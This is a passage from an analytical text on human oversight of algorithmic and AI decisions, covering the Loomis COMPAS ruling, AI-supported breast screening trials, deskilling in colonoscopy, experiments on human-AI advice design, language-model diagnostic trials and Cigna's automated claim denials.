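Courts also use risk scores after conviction, when a defendant's sentence depends on more than predicted risk. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether using the scores in sentencing was constitutional. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A COMPAS report rated him high risk on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools. He was sentenced to six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

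Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the score because the company that made COMPAS kept its weights secret. He also argued that he was being judged by group data instead of as an individual, and that the score took his gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It noted that he could check the 21 answers about his record that the report partly relied on, such as his 12 previous arrests, and that using gender made the predictions more accurate. It also held that a score based on group data, when considered alongside other facts, gives the judge more complete information and so helps to tailor the sentence to the individual.

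The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report must include warnings that the weights are secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders too high, and that scores identify high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk people. A young, unemployed person with a history of failed supervision can score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence.

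These limits are hard to apply. A judge who decides that an offender is too risky for probation has, in most cases, decided to imprison him, so the forbidden use of the score is very close to the permitted one. The warnings advise caution but don't specify how far judges should discount a score. The trial judge said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and he may have been right, but people are poor at identifying what influenced them. In her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Abrahamson wanted judges to put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. That would help an appeal court find bad reasons, though a judge could still write good reasons for a decision he had already made because of the score.

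Secrecy was the most avoidable problem. The PSA shows that a court can use a score whose points anyone can look up.

### What a prediction leaves out

The Wisconsin court listed deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution among the purposes of sentencing, and observed that a forecast of future crime has no bearing on how much punishment someone deserves for a past one. Prediction suits bail better, because the judges Angelova and colleagues studied could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct. But a forecast that the roofer will miss court doesn't show that jail is the right response. He may need a reminder or someone to look after his daughter. The better judges in that study were much more likely to order treatment or counselling.

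Risk scores may also predict the wrong outcome. Tools like the PSA predict arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on what people do. For this reason, the model in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* was trained on convictions instead. This protects people whom the police wrongly arrest, but it misses crimes that never lead to a conviction.

Even a perfect forecast wouldn't determine how much risk justifies locking up someone whom the law presumes innocent. The US Supreme Court has held, in a passage quoted by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, that "liberty is the norm" and detention before trial a carefully limited exception. Somebody still has to choose the risk score at which that exception applies. Dressel, who ran the experiment with amateurs, told Yale Scientific that pretrial decisions shouldn't depend on risk at all. New York moved some way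 towards this view in 2020, when it began releasing without bail most people charged with nonviolent offences, whatever their predicted risk.

The remaining defendants have an interest in being heard. Some people would defend that interest even if the algorithm predicted perfectly, because they think a judge must be able to answer for a decision or show mercy. Actual hearings often fall short of this. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing where a prosecutor's representative asked for $300 bail for a man with three pending cases. The man stood silent, but he at least had a public defender to ask for a second chance before the commissioner decided. The commissioner called it a close call and followed the PSA, which favoured release.

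In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing began. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. The judges who did so badly against the algorithm were therefore, like the algorithm, working mostly from paper, and the study can't show how well they would have done if they had listened to defendants. If the roofer had appeared there, he could have explained about the hospital only after the judge had decided.

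## Breast screening with AI support

A radiologist usually reads a screening mammogram without meeting the woman, much as those judges decided bail before hearing the defendant. The woman loses less by this than the roofer did, because the radiologist only has to decide whether the X-ray looks suspicious enough to call her back for more tests, and the woman could rarely say anything that would change that decision. Mistakes are also discovered more reliably than in bail decisions, because further tests reveal false alarms and many missed cancers cause symptoms before the next screening. Software that helps people decide ought to work well here, and it did in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women.

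### One radiologist or two

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial instead used software to give each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings on the images for the radiologists.

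*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of examinations went to a single reader and the rest to two. For every 100 women, radiologists therefore did 90 + (2 × 10) = 110 readings, instead of the 200 needed when every examination is read twice. That is 45 per cent fewer, close to the 44 per cent cut in workload that the trial measured.

The software informs radiologists by marking the image, and it also replaces some of their work. A radiologist still judges every mammogram, but the software's score determines how much human attention each one gets. For nine women in ten, a second radiologist no longer checks for what the first one missed.

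A programme could instead keep both radiologists and add the software as a third reader, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. This fits much better with the idea of informing people without replacing them, but it saves no labour. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries already struggle to keep up double reading because they lack experienced breast radiologists. In those countries, the realistic alternative to the software may be a single radiologist with no help.

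### More cancers found, and perhaps too many

The trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection figures in the first row below come from an earlier analysis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews both that analysis and the final results.

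| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got the all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software helped radiologists find more cancers without raising more false alarms. The 12 per cent fall in cancers found between screenings is less certain. ecancer presents it as an effect of the AI, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20 per cent worse on this measure, and they narrowly succeeded.

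The share of cancers found at screening is the number found at screening divided by the total found at screening or before the next one. With AI, this is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5 per cent. If cancers between screenings had stayed at 1.76, the share would still have risen to 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76) = 78 per cent, so most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer appearing afterwards.

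Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding one leads to treatment she didn't need. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. In the trial, radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Most of the other extra cancers would have been found at a later screening or never caused harm, and the trial can't show how many belong in each group. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers finding the extra cancers a benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but Sánchez points out that none of the trial's reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths.

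The single reader matters most when the software flags nothing unusual. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version used in MASAI on Norwegian mammograms. That version gave the top score to 87 per cent of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45 per cent of those that appeared later. Under the Swedish rule, only one radiologist would have looked at the images of more than half of the women whose cancers appeared later.

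### When the radiologist looks first

Germany's PRAIM study kept two radiologists reading each woman's mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The software tagged the least suspicious 57 per cent of examinations as normal before anyone read them. For the most suspicious 1.5 per cent, it showed an alert only if a radiologist had judged the images normal. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

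Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and recalled about as many women. This is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial because the women were not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it to read examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before statistical correction, the rates were 6.4 with the software and 6.0 without it, though the larger corrected gap held up in several checks. The research team included staff of Vara, which makes the software. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so, which makes overdiagnosis a greater worry than in the Swedish trial.

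The alerts come close to satisfying the design claim. They arrive before the decision takes effect, show where to look and leave the radiologist free to disagree. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also right.

Radiologists also overrode the "normal" tag and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. Counted as in the bail example, 20 overrides were correct and 1,885 were wrong, so the overrides lowered accuracy. But missing a cancer is far worse than recalling a healthy woman. If it is more than about 94 times as bad (1,885 ÷ 20), as many women would probably say it is, the overrides did more good than harm.

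At the study's average of 39 seconds per reading, reading each "normal" examination once would take more than 80 hours for each of those 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody read these examinations, detection would still be 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and recalls would be 15 per cent lower. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, software working alone found 98 per cent as many cancers as two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

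On these figures, accuracy alone is a weak reason to have a person read every mammogram. But the 20 cancers may understate what a careful reader would find. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 on untagged ones, and the researchers accept that the tag may exploit automation bias. Having nobody read the images would also face a legal obstacle, because the all-clear would then probably be a solely automated decision based on health data, which has to meet Article 22's stricter conditions.

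### Whether doctors keep their skill

A radiologist can correct the software only if she can still find cancers without it. The best-known evidence that doctors may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, the use of a camera to inspect the bowel and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using software to point out growths in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off according to the date, so the researchers could see how doctors did without it.

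Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of those they examined without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the software.

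Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many of these examinations as before. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find.

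The rate with the software switched on was 25.3 per cent, also below the original 28.4. The software usually raises detection, so something besides lost skill may have lowered both rates. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

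| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the software. They also gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the software, so they may never have relied on it.

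Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days. That would be reassuring for a hospital whose software breaks down, but less so for oversight, because a doctor who supervises software is always still using it, like the Polish doctors and unlike the Norwegians, who no longer had it.

A three-year Japanese study also found no decline in unaided detection, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring. But a letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the software. It suggests that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a doctor's score on the usual measure could improve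 while her patients did worse.

Nobody has shown that radiologists in the Swedish or German programmes have lost any skill. But the Swedish method would make such a loss more dangerous, because most images have only one reader. It also gives radiologists about 44 per cent fewer readings to practise on, and trainees might never build the skill, which Guest would call displacement. Future software also depends on this skill, since radiologists marked up more than 200,000 of the images that Vara used to train its models.

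Vara also updated its models three times during the German study, and a new version can make new mistakes that skilled readers may not notice. Sánchez cites a hospital model for predicting sepsis whose failings did not show up in routine use. Programmes therefore need good radiologists and also statistics on missed cancers. They could also copy the Polish trial and switch the software off on some days, with two radiologists reading every image, to check how well people still do without it.

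### What patients think, and what they lose

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, asked 478 people in North America to imagine themselves as patients. In each scenario, either a health professional or an AI app examined their data and decided whether they had a condition, or whether they would get a kidney or a ventilator. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how dehumanising the treatment was and how much it respected their dignity.

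| Decision | Dehumanising: human / AI | Dignified: human / AI |
|---|---|---|
| Condition diagnosed | 2.50 / 3.17 | 3.69 / 3.39 |
| No condition diagnosed | 2.78 / 3.26 | 3.55 / 3.14 |
| Kidney or ventilator granted | 2.62 / 3.31 | 3.55 / 3.37 |
| Kidney or ventilator refused | 3.01 / 3.52 | 3.06 / 2.80 |

Participants found the AI more dehumanising than a human every time. They even rated an app that granted the kidney or ventilator as more dehumanising than a person who refused it. The difference between human and AI on dignity was statistically significant only for diagnosis. In the kidney and ventilator decisions, which are closer to an insurer's decision about paying for care, getting what they needed mattered more to participants than who decided. Human decisions drew the same kind of complaint. One participant refused by a health professional felt "treated as a number in an equation".

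These people imagined an app deciding alone about someone with symptoms, whereas a woman at screening usually feels well and a radiologist reads her images. Formosa and colleagues cite a survey closer to her situation, in which a representative sample of Dutch people opposed letting AI read screening mammograms by itself but gave some support to AI as a backup for human readers. The Swedish method falls between these two uses of AI.

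The woman has a better chance that screening will find a cancer, with no greater risk of a false alarm. In most cases a second radiologist no longer reads her images, but she doesn't lose a conversation, because ordinary double reading doesn't include one. It is hard to see how using the software wrongs her in Kant's sense, since she had no reasons to give that anyone refused to hear. She might still object if nobody told her about the software. The German sites informed women about it, but an ethics committee waived the need for their consent to the study.

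A woman can do little to contest a wrong reading of her mammogram. Unlike an Uber driver, who knows when his account has been blocked, a woman with a missed cancer gets an all-clear letter and has no reason to challenge it. Her protection has to come from the programme's own checks.

A woman's own views matter much more if the radiologist finds something. If she has carcinoma in situ, the best treatment may depend on how she weighs surgery now against the risk of cancer later, and no score can settle that for her. Hospitals could use the time radiologists save to discuss such choices with patients, but the Swedish trial measured the saving and not how hospitals used it.

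## Experiments on how to advise a human decision-maker

German radiologists saw an alert only after they had judged an image normal. The designers could have shown the alert at the start, given reasons for it, or left it out. Experimenters compare such choices by giving similar people the same cases with the advice in different forms. Their results are direct evidence on whether better information leads to better human decisions.

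### Better than people, but not the best

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to measure how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. They then compared the combination with the better of the two alone. Suppose a doctor gets 70 per cent of cases right, a program gets 80, and the doctor using the program gets 76. The program has improved the doctor's accuracy, but the combination is still less accurate than the program alone.

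On average, the combinations did worse than this benchmark, with an effect size of −0.23. The effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score 2.3 points below the better of the two. The combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64, or 6.4 points on the same test.

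The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made things worse (−0.54), but when people were better, the combination beat both (0.46). In one study, people correctly classified 55 per cent of hotel reviews as fake or genuine, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. With the same set-up for identifying birds, people got 81 per cent right, the AI again 73, and the two together 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the machine.

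Combinations also did worse at decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), than at creating things such as text or images (0.19). The gain for creation could be due to chance, but the difference between the two is statistically significant. Someone writing a report with AI can supply the idea and leave the routine passages to the software, but in most of the decision experiments the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person usually made the final choice.

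That counts against the design claim, because more than 95 per cent of the systems left the final decision to a person. But being given an answer to accept or reject differs from being given fuller information. The loss may also have been fading, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it disappeared when the analysis was limited to studies from 2022–23.

The shortfall of human-AI combinations has since reappeared in experiments with generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for such experiments and extract the numbers from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people without it, with an effect size of 0.53. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, the combinations did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 when eight unusual experiments were excluded. Results were better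 when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways.

If the law requires a bank to keep a loan officer, the useful comparison is between the officer with software and the officer alone, which usually shows that the software helps. The harder benchmark matters for judging whether the officer should decide at all.

### Facts that only one side has

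Suppose a person and a machine each get 80 of 100 cases right. If they fail on the same 20 cases, someone choosing between their answers can't get more than 80 right. If their errors are independent, both fail on only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cases, so someone who always knew which to trust would get 96 right. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may fail together because both rely on the same literature, data or assumptions.

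A person who knows something the machine doesn't is more likely to make different errors from the machine's, as the better bail judges probably did. Experiments that give the person and the machine the same written case remove that advantage. They test whether people can judge the machine's answer, but not whether a loan officer would have phoned the electrician and learned about her wrist.

In one experiment, the participants did start with all the facts. Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, by a GP who was one of the researchers, describes how members of the public read about a common medical situation, then used either a chatbot or whatever they would normally consult at home. Those with a chatbot were less likely to identify the condition and no better at choosing where to seek help. Yet the chatbots identified relevant conditions in the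 vast majority of cases when the researchers gave them the same descriptions directly.

Information got lost in both directions. Some participants left out details, and the chatbots misinterpreted others. The chatbots often mentioned the right condition, but participants didn't always notice it or remember it when they gave their final answer. So a fact available to either the participant or the chatbot may still play no part in the decision. The participants were lay people, so the result can't show how well a doctor would pass on what she had learned from a patient.

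Designers can also let people use their own knowledge where it is most reliable, as the selective advice did in the hiring experiment McDowell describes.

### Explanations make wrong advice persuasive too

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad, as they should. It used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

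An example shows why that might leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose a person and an AI each get 80 per cent of cases right, and their errors are independent. An explanation persuades the person to accept 10 more recommendations, 8 right and 2 wrong. On her own, she would have got 80 per cent of each group right, so she gains 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 correct answers and loses 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, she would gain 1.9 and lose only 0.4, even though she was no better at spotting its mistakes. This may be why earlier studies, as Bansal and colleagues note, found benefits from explanations only when the AI was better than both the people alone and the human-AI team.

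The form of an explanation may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without help, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms.

| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
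|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 2.5 points, not significant | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

When the first diagnosis in the list of five was wrong, most radiologists gave it anyway, even though a list seems to invite comparison. Step-by-step reasoning did best, partly because asking for it also made GPT-4 more accurate. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. But this excluded many of the cases where the advice could have made a difference, and an analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured the reasoning. The study offers some support for detailed reasoning, but it can't show how much of the gain came from radiologists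 checking that reasoning.

Citations don't solve the problem either. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors who assess skin conditions, each on 16 questions. The researchers didn't tell them beforehand that the model's answer or its citations would be wrong on some questions. The model made the doctors more accurate but also led them to rely on it when it was wrong, as one would expect if doctors accept more advice, both correct and incorrect, from a model that is usually right.

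### Asking for the person's answer first

A loan officer who sees "refuse" before opening the file may read everything in it as a reason to refuse. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they saw a recommendation. Participants had to give their own answer first, ask for the advice, or wait for it. These designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation straight away.

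Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, reports that designs meant to help people resist wrong advice did not produce significantly better decisions overall. People who resist wrong advice may also resist some right advice. Participants liked the more effective designs least, and most of the benefit went to people who enjoy thinking hard. If an employer introduced such a design, staff might soon ask for it to be switched off.

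Asking the reviewer for an answer first also records what she thought before the software could influence her, so an inspector can check whether her changes of mind corrected errors or introduced them. Uber had no comparable evidence to show the Amsterdam court about its team in Kraków.

A system can also give advice while someone is still gathering facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based system that made suggestions during a simulated appointment. A suggestion can prompt the doctor to ask another question while the patient is still there. It could also narrow the doctor's questions, and the researchers saw signs of over-reliance.

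### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller, a computer scientist, objects that delaying a recommendation still leaves people reacting to it. He imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both give good advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are considering, then gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

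Miller proposes "evaluative AI", software that works like Prudence. It can rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which of the rest to examine, and the software supplies evidence for and against each one. His example, which the table adapts, is a mark on a patient's back that could be any of seven skin conditions.

| What the doctor sees | Recommendation with explanation | Evidence for and against |
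|---|---|---|
| First | "Basal cell carcinoma" | Three of the seven conditions, including melanoma, highlighted as likely |
| For basal cell carcinoma | Its position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding | The same |
| Against basal cell carcinoma | Nothing | Asymmetric shape, itching, recent change of colour |
| On melanoma | At most, why it is less likely | Evidence on both sides, if she asks |

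Asymmetry and a recent change of colour are warning signs of melanoma, the more dangerous cancer. The left-hand screen omits them because they don't support the answer it shows.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies the idea to images of skin cancer, using a measure called weight of evidence. For each finding, the measure compares how common the finding is in people with the disease and in people without it:

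weight of evidence = log (probability of the finding with the disease ÷ probability without it).

A positive weight counts for the disease and a negative one against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that bleeding occurs in 40 per cent of basal cell carcinomas and 10 per cent of other marks, a ratio of 4. Asymmetry occurs in 20 per cent of carcinomas and 50 per cent of other marks, a ratio of 0.4. If the initial chance of carcinoma is 20 per cent, the odds are 1 to 4. A doctor who hears only about the bleeding should raise them to 4 to 4, or 50 per cent. One who also hears about the asymmetry should multiply by 0.4, which gives 1.6 to 4, or about 29 per cent, assuming the two findings are independent. The one-sided screen therefore leaves the doctor far too confident, even though every fact on it is true.

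Tests of Miller's idea have had mixed results. In a 2024 experiment by Le and colleagues, people classed houses as low, medium or high in price. Those who saw evidence for the different options made better decisions than those who got a recommendation, and took no longer. Kornowicz (2024) describes that study in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* and reports a less encouraging one, in which 375 people in Germany used 20 facts, such as age and education, to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income.

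| Help | Error score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The error score is the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth. An estimate of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the person earns more than the median and 0.64 if not. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The differences in error could be due to chance, but the extra time participants took with evidence could not. The last row comes closest to Miller's proposal, because participants chose when to look at the evidence, and only 63 per cent opened both sides every time.

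This is a weak test of what an expert would do, because the participants were lay people who made only four estimates each and the model was not much better than they were. It still supports Miller's own worry that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier to use.

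Miller recommends his approach for serious, infrequent decisions by people who have time to explore the options. It could suit a doctor discussing cancer treatment or an officer with an hour to review the electrician's file, but a radiologist who spends 39 seconds on a mammogram could hardly use it.

### Doctors with language models

The best-known trial of a language model with doctors took place in late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources. For each case, a doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose one and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in marked the whole answer.

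The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Both groups of doctors had to weigh evidence for and against, much as Miller recommends, but this wasn't enough to let them benefit from a better adviser. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure why they failed to benefit. The doctors may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

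GPT-4 also had advantages. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave it, while the doctors had no special training in using it. Clinicians had already examined the patients and written up the findings, which is a large part of diagnosis. The 92 per cent figure is based on only six cases.

Researchers then tried to improve the collaboration. *From Tool to Teammate*, for example, tested a version of GPT-4 customised to reason through cases with clinicians. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which went beyond diagnosis, 92 doctors decided what to do for patients in five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems* explains that such decisions usually have several reasonable options rather than one right answer. They are therefore more like the creation tasks in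 which combinations did better.

People who know the least gain the most. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students with a language model got 77.5 per cent of diagnoses right, against 32.4 per cent without one. In one case, 85 per cent of those with the model identified a rare blood vessel disease that nobody in the other group recognised. Students who couldn't have identified the disease themselves would also struggle to notice when the model is wrong.

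The trials above all used written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) instead tested GPT-4o in the care of 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, treated the patients. As an officer filled in the record, the software checked it and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions.

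Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the software and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the software, but the data were also consistent with a slight increase. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Officers with the software wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied, perhaps because they never saw the screen.

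The officers often failed to act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 per cent of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed it fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The experts considered the officers' decisions unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it happened even though the advice arrived during the visit, while the officer could still act on it.

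### Which results may not last

The trials that found little benefit are the most likely to become outdated, because they used GPT-4 or GPT-4o and much stronger systems now exist. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a benchmark for its time, not a fixed estimate. CNA describes an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1, no longer a leading model, outperformed experienced doctors at diagnosing real emergency patients. A stronger adviser could raise doctors' scores even if they were no better at using it.

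Findings that people and AI together beat both alone may also not hold as AI improves. In the bird experiment, people were better than the AI to begin with, which will be true of fewer tasks. People and AI together could then fall further behind AI alone, as they would when judges overrule a more accurate risk tool. Accepting the AI's advice uncritically would do less harm on average, as the arithmetic of explanations shows, but people might find the remaining errors harder to spot.

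People's habits will probably change more slowly. They leave out details, skip evidence that takes effort to read and forget what they have read. According to Business Standard, studies with newer chatbots suggest the same communication problems remain. Better software might reduce some of these problems by prompting users for missing information.

Software could also take over some of the fact-finding that now gives people an advantage. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports on a system that chooses which tests to order and makes the diagnosis. In simulated cases, it was more accurate than generalist doctors, and its tests had a lower estimated cost. A bank's software could likewise ask the electrician why her income stopped in March. To show that an officer still adds something, an experiment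 would have to let both the officer and the software question her.

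## Health insurers and the doctors who sign denials

The doctors in those experiments read each case before they answered. But a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, denied claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed the denials, but it is disputed whether they used any medical judgment.

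### Fifty denials in ten seconds

American insurers don't pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. Normally a nurse screens a doubtful claim, and then a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviews it and decides. Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid many claims for cheap tests.

Cigna reviewed claims with a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company drew up a list of tests and the diagnoses that justified each one, and software compared the codes on every claim with the list. When they didn't match, the software passed the claim to a medical director for denial. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty denials took about ten seconds. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about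 100 hours of doctors' time in total.

Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had found he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. This was a bad reason, since only a test could have revealed one, but van Terheyden could at least contest it. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer overruled Cigna, and the company paid.

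Cigna replied that PxDx covers only about 50 cheap procedures, applies after the patient has been treated, and pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks automatically. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with another diagnosis code, and those in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient for it. The company said its medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match, and told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say they could reject claims without examining them. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers.

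Some of this matters, since nobody went without a test because of PxDx. But no doctor needed to read the 94 per cent of claims, and the argument is about the other 6 per cent. If that percentage and ProPublica's count of 300,000 are both right, the software checked about 5 million claims in those two months (300,000 ÷ 0.06). In its answer to a class action, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label makes no difference to a patient, just as Robodebt's use of simple division made no difference to the people it affected.

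The U.S. District Court has dismissed several of the patients' claims against Cigna. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. The court's *Minute Order* (2026) from April gives Cigna until 23 December to respond.

### A doctor's daily caseload

Anyone who knows how many cases a reviewer handles can work out the most time each one could have received:

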